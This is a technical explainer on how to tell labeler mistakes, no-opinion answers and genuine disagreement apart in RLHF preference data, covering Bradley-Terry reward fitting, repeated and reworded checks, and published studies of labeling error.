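# Telling Labeler Mistakes from Genuine Disagreement in Preference Data

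## What preference labels record and why a split vote is ambiguous

Preference data are records of people's judgments about which of two or more responses from an AI system is better. These people are called labelers, and a preference label is one labeler's record of which response is better, or a rating of one response. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, collect these labels because most people can pick the better of two answers, even for the many requests where nobody can write down what makes an answer good. Developers usually then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns the judgments into a numerical score and trains the language model to produce responses that score highly.

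Labelers often disagree. Some of the disagreement comes from mistakes, which are labels that the labeler would withdraw after rereading the item and the instructions, or that rest on a false factual belief. Some of it is dissent, a minority label that the labeler understands and would stand by. Some comes from people who have no opinion on the item and click only because the form requires an answer. A developer may want to discard the mistakes and the no-opinion answers and keep the dissent, but all three look alike in the data.

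### How developers collect the labels

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled the method up to deep neural networks. Their contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and usually chose the better clip within three to five seconds. They could also mark the clips as equally good or impossible to compare.

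For language models, an item is a prompt with candidate responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors selected with a screening test. A labeler ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. These labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate group hired without the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time.

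Labeling interfaces have since multiplied. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle, eight-point scales with no tie, thumbs-up buttons, and pairs of answers that ChatGPT has shown to its users. Anthropic's early work on Claude used the eight-point scale, but the researchers reduced each rating to A or B before training. Developers typically buy labels from a vendor under long written instructions that both agree on, and receive the data in weekly batches. A smaller contract may cost around $500,000 and run for six weeks. AI models now also supply some of the preference data, but the leading developers do not publish how much.

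Much of the disagreement between labelers is missing from published data. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, point out that the major public preference datasets contain either one labeler's answer per item or a single merged answer. NVIDIA first released its HelpSteer2 dataset with only the mean of the labelers' scores, and released the individual scores later.

### From labels to a trained model

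A reward model is a second model, usually a language model with a new final layer, that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies the textbook, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. That difference equals the logarithm of the odds of preferring A, r(A) − r(B) = ln(P/(1 − P)). A gap of 0.41 means a 60% chance of preferring A, and a gap of 2.2 means a 90% chance.

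Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. If 60 labelers choose A and 40 choose B, fitting minimizes −60 ln P − 40 ln(1 − P), where P is the predicted probability of choosing A. The minimum is at P = 0.6, so the fitted gap between the scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Gaps add, so if B also beats a third response C by 60 to 40, the formula predicts that 69% will prefer A to C. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that, given enough data, fitting recovers the share of comparisons that each response wins, however the votes arose, provided some set of scores can reproduce those shares. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 60 to 40, no set of scores can reproduce the shares, and the closest fit is 50/50 for every pair.

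In the last step, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty, weighted by a factor β, that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. If training reaches the best trade-off between reward and penalty, it multiplies the odds of A against B by e raised to the power gap/β, so a small β magnifies small reward gaps. With β at 0.1, the gap from a 60/40 vote multiplies those odds by about 58, and response B nearly disappears from the model's output. That is a good result if the 40 votes for B were mistakes, but if they came from people with different tastes, the model now gives two in five users the answer they like less.

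### One vote, four explanations

Xu and colleagues reproduce an item whose prompt asks for recipes for five blue cocktails. Response A goes straight to the ingredients, response B opens with a friendly introduction, and the two labelers shown chose different responses. Suppose 100 labelers vote on this pair and 60 choose A. At least four different groups of people would produce that count.

| The labelers | How 60% for A comes about | Fitted reward gap | Share who would switch on a second showing |
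|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A, but each answer has a 40% chance of being a slip | 60% of answers escape a slip | 0.41 | 48% |
| 60% sincerely prefer A and 40% sincerely prefer B | 60% choose their favorite | 0.41 | 0% |
| 20% firmly prefer A and 80% click at random | 20%, plus half of 80% | 0.41 | 40% |
| Everyone leans weakly to A and picks it six times in ten | 60% of answers follow the lean | 0.41 | 48% |

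The reward gap is 0.41 in every row, but it is a fair measure of strength only when people lean weakly toward A. When everyone prefers A but many choose B by mistake, 0.41 badly understates A's lead. When people sincerely differ, the item is contested, meaning that informed, careful people disagree about it because their values or tastes differ. A single number for how much better A is then doesn't describe anyone's preference.

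Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a labeler answers at random, because the chance of human error does not fall to zero even when one option is far better. The 60/40 vote then implies a gap of 0.45. If the assumed chance were 80%, the same vote would imply an infinite gap in A's favor. The vote count fits both assumptions equally well, so a developer has to learn the error rate from another source. A tie button doesn't help either if the fitting step discards what it records. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each option, so 20 votes for A and 80 ties give the same totals as 60 votes for A and 40 for B.

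This difficulty is general, and *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves how far it extends. In the paper's model, each labeler has a stable leaning on the item, from +1 (always A) to −1 (always B). A labeler with no strict preference who is forced to choose effectively flips a coin. Anonymous votes determine only the average leaning, which here is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Persistent disagreement, defined as the variance of the leanings across labelers, can be anywhere from 0 to 0.96 on a 60/40 vote. It is 0 if everyone slips or leans weakly, 0.16 in the group with the random clickers, and 0.96 if the labelers sincerely differ. The share of answers given without a strict preference can be anything up to 80%.

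Collecting more votes only makes the 60% estimate more precise. If two groups produce the same vote count, any test that uses only anonymous votes will be wrong about one of them at least half the time. In simulations with 512 anonymous votes per item, a rule that had to choose between cleaning up noise, personalizing, and asking further questions did little better than guessing. Reward models that output a spread of scores have the same problem because they learn from the same votes.

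Preference labels also don't record how strongly people feel. Sixty people who barely prefer A and forty who strongly prefer B produce the same count as sixty who strongly prefer A and forty who barely prefer B. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that when users differ, no method can learn their average reward from anonymous preferences.

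### Information that might separate the cases

The most direct remedy is to show the same labeler the same item twice. Two different labelers disagree on a 60/40 item 48% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues prove that this figure, minus the rate at which single labelers contradict themselves, equals half the persistent disagreement. Repeats can therefore identify sincere division, where nobody switches answers, and, with enough data, random clicking. They can't distinguish constant slipping from weak leaning, because labelers contradict themselves 48% of the time in both cases. The proof also assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, which fails if labelers remember what they chose. A stable difference isn't necessarily a difference in values, since two labelers who read the instructions differently will also disagree every time. An option to abstain would expose the no-opinion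 answers directly, provided the people without opinions use it.

Developers can mix in questions with an agreed right answer to help distinguish frequent mistakes from weak preferences, which repeated labeling cannot do. A labeler who makes mistakes on 40% of all items will fail about 40% of these questions, but someone whose preferences among cocktail recipes are merely weak may pass them all. Patterns across many items also help. A labeler who repeatedly picks the plain response has shown a preference, while choices that follow no pattern probably don't reflect one, at least on that kind of item. Labelers can also state their reasons, which help put a disagreement in context, though Xu and colleagues note that reasons do not fully settle which labels are errors.

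The remaining, less obvious source is a labeler's estimate of what share of other labelers will choose each answer. Chen, Kong and Lu (2021), in *Equal Affection or Random Selection*, compare two questions that might each split a group 50/50: whether people prefer dogs or cats, and whether they prefer realism or liberalism. Respondents know which pet they prefer, but many may not understand the terms in the second question and may choose at random. So the researchers also ask each person what percentage of others will give each answer. They expect dog lovers and cat lovers to give different predictions, because people tend to see their own tastes as common, while people who chose at random have no such reason to differ.

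### Beliefs, scores and honest answers

Methods that use labelers' predictions about others, or that pay labelers by comparing them with one another, rely on a few ideas from probability and game theory. A prior is what a person believes before seeing a piece of evidence, and a posterior is what they believe afterwards. A labeler's own opinion can be evidence about what other people prefer. For example, a labeler might think it equally likely that 70% of people prefer A and that 30% do, so her prior estimate of A's share is 50%. She then reads the responses and finds that she prefers A. She is more likely to prefer A if most people do, so she now gives the 70% possibility a probability of 0.7, and her posterior estimate of A's share rises to 58%. If she had preferred B, it would have fallen to 42%. Many theorems in this field assume a common prior, meaning that all labelers start with the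 same beliefs about how opinions are distributed.

A proper scoring rule scores probability forecasts so that a forecaster expects the highest score when she states her real belief. For example, if the score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome, someone who believes in a 70% chance of rain expects −0.61 from saying 70% and −0.76 from saying 90%. Such a rule rewards reporting a belief honestly, but it may not reward the work of forming a good one. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, describes a study by Jason Hartline and colleagues of students grading each other's work. Under one scoring rule, a student who gave every paper 80% could earn an accuracy score of 96% without telling good work from bad.

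Scoring rules require an outcome to score against. A labeler's prediction of how others will vote can be scored against the actual vote, but a preference between two cocktail recipes has no such outcome. Preferences are usually scored against other labelers' answers instead, so each labeler's best answer depends on what the others do. In a truthful equilibrium, honest reporting is each labeler's best choice as long as the others report honestly.

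The simplest payment of this kind is a dollar for matching another labeler picked at random. If the others are honest, the labeler above, who prefers A and expects 58% of others to do so, does best to say A. If her preference were reversed, she would do best to say B, so honesty is an equilibrium. Another equilibrium is for all labelers to click the first response, since they then match every time. Honesty stops being an equilibrium when one answer is clearly popular, so paying only for agreement discourages dissent on the items where it is rare. For example, if everyone thinks A's share is equally likely to be 80% or 60%, a labeler who prefers B still expects two thirds of the others to choose A, and she earns more by hiding her view.

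A better rule may come with a proof that honesty is an equilibrium. If the proof's assumptions hold, people who follow the equilibrium report what they think, but what they think may still be wrong. A labeler who prefers a medical answer because they wrongly believe it gives a safe dose is choosing honestly, yet the label is a mistake. Paying for honesty also can't recover an opinion that a labeler was too tired to form; the Stanford chapter cites evidence that doctors' prescribing shifts over the day as fatigue builds up. Even if all hundred labelers in the cocktail example answered honestly, the forty votes for B could result from a difference in taste or a shared misreading of the prompt.

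## What counts as a mistake, and how much disagreement is error

Published estimates of how much disagreement is error range from under 0.1% to about 25%, mainly because researchers use different rules for what counts as an error. Some cases are easy to settle by asking whether the labeler would withdraw the label or whether the label rests on a false belief, but others remain open.

### Eight reasons for the same vote

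Suppose a parent asks a chatbot, "My 15-year-old wants to go vegan. Should I let her?" Response A says yes in three plain sentences and recommends a vitamin B12 supplement. Response B says the decision is up to the parents, sets out the arguments under headings and doesn't mention supplements. Labelers are told to choose the more helpful response. Most choose A, but eight choose B, each for a different reason.

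| Kind of label | Why this labeler chose B | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Prefers A but clicks the wrong button | Mistake |
| Misread instruction | Thinks the form asks for the worse response | Mistake |
| False factual belief | Thinks vegetables supply plenty of B12, so A's advice looks wrong | Mistake |
| No-opinion answer | Has no view on the two responses, but the form requires an answer | Neither |
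| Deliberate low effort | Clicks B on every item without reading | Borderline |
| Different reading of "helpful" | Thinks a helpful response lays out the arguments and leaves the choice to the parent | Borderline |
| Taste | Finds text with headings easier to read | Dissent |
| Value | Believes that parents should decide what their children eat | Dissent |

Some labelers give an answer without having an opinion to withdraw or stand by. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. According to research reviewed in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The answers change from one occasion to the next and don't predict the person's behavior. Well-informed people also give them on questions they haven't thought about before.

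If a labeler clicks B without reading the responses, her label isn't necessarily wrong, because she might have chosen B after reading both. But the label carries no information about her preference, so a developer loses nothing by discarding it.

A labeler who reads "helpful" differently from others is making a mistake only if the instructions define the word. If they say that a helpful response gives a direct answer, he would withdraw his vote after rereading them, but if they leave the word open, his vote is genuine disagreement. A developer can therefore turn disagreement into mistakes by tightening the instructions, which raises agreement but may make the measurement less valid. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) describe how UCLA researchers who pursued high agreement in classifying television violence ended up putting *America's Funniest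 Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts disagreement differently, by whether it comes from the data, the task or the labelers, and by whether it is systematic or random. Systematic disagreement follows a pattern that a model can learn, but that pattern may still come from mistakes. For example, a labeler who misreads the instructions makes the same mistake on every item.

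### The debate over human label variation

The language researcher Barbara Plank introduced the term "human label variation" in 2022 for legitimate disagreement, as distinct from errors such as misclicks. Xu and colleagues, who include Plank, write that early language researchers gave experts narrow tasks and treated any disagreement as error, while later researchers found that models could learn something useful from it. They argue that developers should now preserve the variation for its own sake, because preference data influence whose values a model reflects. Where a system must give a single answer, they suggest following the example of courts, which issue one binding ruling and publish the dissenting opinions.

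Kraus and Kroll treat disagreement about how often the name "Susan" appears in a document as noise that a researcher should remove. They think the researcher should keep disagreement about whether a sentence is sexist, because it draws on people's experiences and beliefs. In their view, labels on subjective questions aren't arbitrary, but they aren't all equally valid either, because tired or confused people label those questions too. The researcher should therefore still use training and short sessions to reduce careless errors.

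Both sides accept that errors and legitimate variation exist, and that an ideal dataset would keep only the variation. They differ over what to do when nobody can tell which is which. Keeping every label preserves the errors, but aggressive cleaning also removes genuine disagreement, so the case for either policy depends partly on how common errors are.

### Asking labelers to judge their own labels

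*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing whether labelers would withdraw their labels. It used natural language inference, in which people decide whether one statement implies another, contradicts it or does neither. People often disagree on this task, even though it looks objective. In an example from Xu and colleagues, 100 labelers judged whether the statement that technological advances generally come in waves implies that advances in electronics come in waves. Of these, 82 said yes, 17 said neither and one saw a contradiction. The 17 may have doubted that a general statement about technology covers electronics. The one vote for a contradiction may be a slip.

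Four labelers gave each of 500 items one or more labels, with a one-sentence reason for every label. At least a month later, the same four people read all 1,933 reasons, including their own, without names attached, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the people who had given it judged that their own reason made sense.

Some errors were obvious. For an item about Jesuits in Asia, one labeler wrote that the speaker "does not understand", although neither statement mentions a speaker. All four labelers rejected that reason, including the one who wrote it. Another item was less clear. Its first statement says that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and its second says that the price can reach $5. One labeler called this a contradiction and later withdrew the reason, but two of the other three accepted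 it. Whether that label counts as an error therefore depends on whether the labeler who gave it or the other labelers decide.

Labelers stood by 89% of their reasons. When each distinct label is counted once per item, 129 of the 878 labels (15%) were errors. The items still had an average of 1.5 valid labels each. When the researchers removed the withdrawn labels, a standard measure of agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement) rose from 0.35 to 0.50. Disagreement relative to chance therefore fell by about 23%, and the rest remained after the labelers' own review.

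These percentages don't carry over directly to preference data. The researchers drew their items from a collection that people were already known to disagree about. Their labelers were master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author, who probably worked more carefully than most paid labelers.

The study also shows that vote counts identify errors poorly. When the researchers ranked labels by how few of the four people had chosen them, 42 of the top 100 were errors, so discarding those 100 would also remove 58 valid labels. Ranking by the other labelers' judgments of the reasons found 47 errors, and GPT-4, which was also given the reasons, found 46. Most of the valid labels that the last two methods flagged were genuine dissent, from items with more than one valid answer.

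Self-review misses mistakes that come from a false belief the labeler still holds a month later. Labelers also read one another's reasons before judging their own, and some may have withdrawn a defensible label because they were outnumbered. Relying on the other labelers' judgment is stricter, since a majority of them accepted only 83% of the reasons. They may catch a false belief that a labeler still holds, but they may also outvote someone who is right.

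*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) analyzes the same data and finds that the four people used the three labels at different rates. Random slips alone would be unlikely to produce these differences, but people understanding the task differently could, so the differences don't establish that each person's labels were valid.

### Counting causes in preference data

The main public preference datasets have no second round in which labelers review their reasons. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead read disputed items to look for likely causes of the disagreement. They obtained the individual labels behind two datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and could call a tie or mark their preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five people scored each response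 from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the score differences.

They called a pair diverging if labelers disagreed about which response was better and at least one labeler had more than a slight preference. By this measure, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. The disagreement was often strong. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some labelers significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other.

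The researchers developed a list of ten causes in four classes by reading 100 diverging pairs from each dataset.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt allows several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
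| Response style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits on what the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Invented facts or other faults in a response | 14% | 24% |

The shares add up to more than 160% in each dataset because a pair can have several causes. Three of the researchers classified 50 more pairs from each dataset and agreed only moderately. Their agreement was 0.59 and 0.58 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

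Xu and colleagues summarize these results as showing that over 30% of examples contain disagreement and that fewer than 25% of those cases are pure annotation error. The first figure holds for the two datasets combined (about 31%), but not for HelpSteer2 alone. The second figure isn't in the original paper, where Zhang and colleagues wrote that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influenced over 75% of disagreements. The remaining cases aren't necessarily labelers' errors, since some may be disputes about refusals.

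The "Errors" row counts disagreements over faults in the responses, so it doesn't measure labelers' mistakes either. A labeler who overlooked an invented fact made a mistake, but one who noticed it and thought it minor did not. The list has no category for slips, misread instructions or random clicking, so the study doesn't estimate how common they are.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than labelers' errors. Their method supports a weaker claim, that most disputed pairs differ in ways people could reasonably disagree about. Almost any two responses differ in length or format, so a researcher can usually find a sensible explanation for a disagreement, even if a labeler clicked the wrong response.

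Lack of skill is probably not the main cause of disagreement, at least in MultiPref. Two ordinary crowd workers and two experts who had passed a screening judged each pair. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time. Some of those disagreements were presumably between a preference and a tie.

The smallest published figure for labeling error comes from the narrowest definition. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) combines preference labels with ratings of each response as good, normal or bad. It counts a label as an error only if the preferred response has a lower rating than the rejected one, which happened in under 0.1% of samples. For most of the data, GPT-4o supplied the ratings and people corrected some of them, so the figure mainly reflects how rarely the labels and ratings contradict each other. The paper uses "disagreement"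 only for differences over how much better the preferred response is, so it doesn't count two people who prefer opposite responses as disagreeing.

### Whether a forced choice creates disagreement

When a form requires a choice, labelers with no preference effectively pick at random, so their labels can split even though they don't disagree. Saravanan and colleagues list the answers that a forced choice hides: a tie, an abstention, a refusal to judge and a view that the responses can't be compared.

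Data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on pairs of responses and can call a tie, suggest that ties are most common when the options are close. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that 11.4% of votes were ties for the typical pair of AI models, compared with 21.1% for models that users liked about equally. Without a tie option, the users who called a tie would have had to pick a side.

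In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) dropped the forced choice. They asked 20 Malaysians about value-laden prompts based on local online discussions, such as whether a private company should use the Malay language. Each prompt had three AI-written responses, and three participants marked each response as acceptable or not and gave a reason. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority of the three participants. A developer who kept only the most popular response would discard the others. On 44 prompts the top responses tied, so the choice of which to keep would be arbitrary.

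The 79% figure is less informative than it looks, because participants who ignored the content and accepted responses at the same overall rate would have produced almost the same result. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they rated, or 65%. If each rating were an independent draw with a 65% chance of acceptance, a response would have a 72% chance of being accepted by at least two of the three participants, and about 80% of prompts would have two or more such responses. Counting only responses that all three participants accepted makes little difference. By that standard, 21.5% of prompts had two or more accepted responses, against about 18% expected by chance.

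Chua and colleagues tested whether participants were accepting responses indiscriminately. They found no sign that participants who accepted more responses agreed with the majority less often, but with only 20 participants, the test could have detected only a strong relationship. The reasons participants wrote are better evidence that they were not accepting responses indiscriminately. On the Malay-language prompt, for example, participants accepted a less popular response because it explained the tension between national identity and the habits of private companies.

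In 225 of 321 cases, a participant in the study found at least two of the three responses acceptable. Chua and colleagues argue that forcing a choice in such cases would produce an artificial winner. By the same reasoning, it could produce artificial disagreement between labelers. However, a person can accept two responses and still clearly prefer one. The study didn't measure preferences, so it can't show how many of these participants would have chosen at random if forced to pick one.

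Offering a tie option can hide real preferences. In a study of expert aesthetic judgments, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), some labelers never called a tie and one did so 25.7% of the time. Those who used ties more agreed less with the group, which suggests they called ties where others could see a difference. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) reports simulations in which people declared no preference whenever the difference was small. Splitting those votes equally between the two options made the estimates more precise but understated the true differences. A tie option therefore removes some random votes but also some weak, genuine preferences.

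### Who decides that a belief is false

To call a label a mistake because it rests on a false belief, someone has to judge the belief. This is easy for the vegan teenager, because unfortified vegetables are not a reliable source of B12. Political items are harder. Chua and colleagues give the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A developer whose answer key contains only 1957 would mark a labeler who prefers 1963 as mistaken. But two labelers could agree on these events and still choose different dates, because they interpret the question differently.

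A false belief makes a label a mistake only if the label depends on it. Suppose a labeler greatly overestimates how much her government spends on foreign aid and prefers the response that argues for cutting it. Her label is a mistake if learning the true figure would change her preference, and genuine disagreement if it wouldn't. Showing her the figure and asking again would help distinguish the two, provided she trusts the source.

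If she doesn't trust it, the methods give different answers. Self-review accepts her label because she stands by it, while an answer key rejects it. A majority vote among labelers would settle this poorly because it would count an unpopular but correct belief as an error. Developers can reduce the problem by naming a reference in advance, such as a medical guideline, and calling a label mistaken only when it depends on a specific claim that the reference refutes. Where experts disagree about the facts, as they do about many effects of economic policy, the developer has no basis for calling either label a mistake.

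## Checking labelers with repeated, reworded and known-answer questions

Developers can check labelers by showing an item twice, swapping the order of the responses, rewording the prompt, or mixing in questions with an agreed right answer. None of this requires labelers to predict one another's answers. The checks are cheap and easy to explain, so a more elaborate method is only worth using if it finds something they miss.

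### Repeating an item

A developer can show a labeler some items again after enough other work that she is unlikely to remember them. The share of answers she changes measures how unstable her labels are but doesn't show the cause. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being a slip, her two answers to an item differ when exactly one is a slip, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. If she instead has no opinion on 36% of items and flips a coin on those, her answers differ on half of them, or 18% of all repeated items.

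The developer therefore has to look at how the changes spread across items and people.

| Cause of the changes | Change rate per item | Change rate per labeler | Even splits over four showings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% slips on everything | 18% on every item | 18% for everyone | 4.9% |
| Coin flips on the same 36% of items | 50% on some, 0% on others | 18% for everyone | 13.5% |
| Coin flips on 36% of items, different for each labeler | 18% on every item | 18% for everyone | 13.5% |
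| 36% of labelers flip coins on everything | 18% on every item | 50% for some, 0% for others | 13.5% |

Showing each item to the same labeler twice is enough to find bad items or labelers who click at random. If the items on which labelers have no opinion vary from person to person, the developer needs to show each item to the same labeler at least four times. With three showings, slips and coin flips both produce mixed answers on 27% of items. With four, coin flips produce even splits more often than slips do.

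Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, express the chance of two matching answers as 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2. Here η is the share of items that the labeler treats carefully, and δ/2 is the chance that she changes her answer even when she is careful. An 18% change rate means that η(1 − δ) is 0.64. The change rate alone can't show whether she is careful on 64% of items and never changes her answer on those, or is careful on every item and still changes 18% of her answers.

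When preferences are close, repeated questions reveal more about a labeler's effort than comparison with an expert does. Suppose 60% of careful labelers prefer response A, and an expert also has a 60% chance of choosing it. A careful labeler then agrees with the expert 52% of the time, and a random clicker agrees 50% of the time. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that on three datasets with many close calls, even an ideal test would need roughly 100 to 500 expert-checked labels per labeler. On repeated questions, a careful labeler with settled views gives the same answer almost every time, while a random clicker does so half the time. However, a labeler who always picks the longer response without reading it also passes every repeat, as does one with a lasting false belief or an unusual reading of the instructions.

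### What repeats have found

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The larger of their two studies analyzed answers from 52 people who saw the same six scenarios up to 20 times over two weeks. On the three scenarios where nearly everyone agreed, at least 99% of answers matched the person's own usual choice. On the three controversial scenarios, 86–88% did, so a person's answers to two showings of the same scenario would differ roughly a fifth of the time.

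A fixed slip rate can't explain this pattern, because a rate low enough for the easy scenarios would produce almost no changes on the hard ones. On the controversial scenarios, individuals made their usual choice from 50% to 100% of the time. Answers changed more when a model fitted to the person's other choices gave the two patients similar priority, so close calls probably explain much of the instability.

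Haste doesn't seem to be the main cause of the changed answers. On the controversial scenarios, answers that went against a person's usual choice took 11 to 14 seconds on average, while other answers took 9 to 10. When a pop-up asked people to confirm their choice, they went back less than 2% of the time, so few of the changes were slips that people noticed at once. The researchers had already dropped sessions in which someone failed an attention check, so a typical pool of paid labelers may be more careless.

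A changed answer can also be a change of mind. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people who had passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions. Depending on the scenario, 6–20% of repeated answers changed on average, and harder scenarios produced more changes. The researchers also fitted a model to each person's choices in each session to see whether the person's priorities shifted. They divided people at the median on both measures:

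- 147 people had stable answers and stable priorities.
- 49 had stable answers but shifting priorities.
- 55 had unstable answers but stable priorities, and they kept weighing many factors.
- 153 were unstable on both, and the weight they gave each factor moved substantially between sessions.

People with stable answers came to rely on fewer factors over time. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a developer should keep their later answers. Or they may have grown tired and started to ignore information, in which case the developer should keep the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, even over several sessions, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

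### Swapping the order and rewording the prompt

Swapping the two responses when a question is repeated can show whether a labeler favors a position on the screen. Suppose she has no view on 20% of items and always clicks the left response on those. She will pick a different response on 20% of repeats if the positions are swapped, and on none if they are kept the same. If she flips a coin instead, she will pick a different response on 10% of repeats either way. A developer who uses both kinds of repeat can therefore tell a position habit from random choice. The check does not detect habits that depend on the responses themselves, such as always picking the longer one.

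A rewording check shows the labeler two versions of a prompt that differ only in wording, to test whether she is judging the content or reacting to particular words. The versions must ask for exactly the same thing, which is easy to get wrong. For example, changing "accurate" to "accurate and complete" adds a requirement.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for pairs of similar prompts with different wording in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. One labeler gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different words. Across three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of labelers' ratings differed by more than 30 points.

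Some of these differences may be reasonable. The two reactor prompts had average ratings of 80 and 65, so labelers as a group saw a difference between them. One prompt mentions ignoring alarms, while the other mentions maximizing power output. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and labelers may not have agreed.

### Ghafouri and colleagues' count of inconsistent labels

Ghafouri and colleagues also estimated how common inconsistency is in PluriHarms and in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. They looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

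Neither figure measures labeler error alone. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had essentially identical responses, so in the others the labeler may have been scoring a real difference. A check on a much wider pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold gave 55% instead of 20%. In PluriHarms, the researchers expected different ratings on four of the seven prompt pairs, and about 106 of the 240 inconsistencies were differences of more than 15 points in the expected direction.

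The strongest evidence comes from 44 PRISM cases in which the same person gave different scores to identical responses from the same model, 35 points apart on average. The researchers sorted these cases into four categories, each with its own remedy.

| Category | What it means | Example | Cases | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The labeler has no preference | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
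| Constructed preference | The labeler forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Ask the question better |
| Measurement artifact | The task or the labeler's reading of it went wrong | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen labelers |
| Genuine preference | The labeler has a real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training |

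The counts don't show how common non-attitudes (no-opinion answers) are, because the researchers selected only cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative and other tasks. They see this pattern as support for their categories, but it is partly built in, because one of their criteria was whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content. They acknowledge that a missing preference and a very unstable one can produce the same scores.

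### Whether to filter out inconsistent labelers

Ghafouri and colleagues then found that the more consistent half of PluriHarms labelers rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. They report that filtering out inconsistent labelers flips the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, and conclude that inconsistency biases the data toward permissiveness.

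This conclusion depends on an unusual measure of inconsistency that doesn't use repeated questions. The researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each labeler's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation they would expect from grouping the same labeler's ratings at random. A labeler with a high ratio counts as inconsistent, even though the prompts within a theme differ and may deserve different ratings.

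Two hypothetical labelers rate six prompts about weapons and six about office gossip. The strict labeler gives 100 to every weapons prompt and 0 to all the gossip. The permissive labeler gives 100 only to the three prompts that ask how to build a weapon, and 0 to the three about weapons history and all the gossip. Each would repeat the same answers if asked again, but for weapons the strict labeler's ratio is 0 and the permissive labeler's is above 1. The measure can therefore make permissive labelers look inconsistent when they are only drawing finer distinctions, and filtering them out would remove a viewpoint along with any noise.

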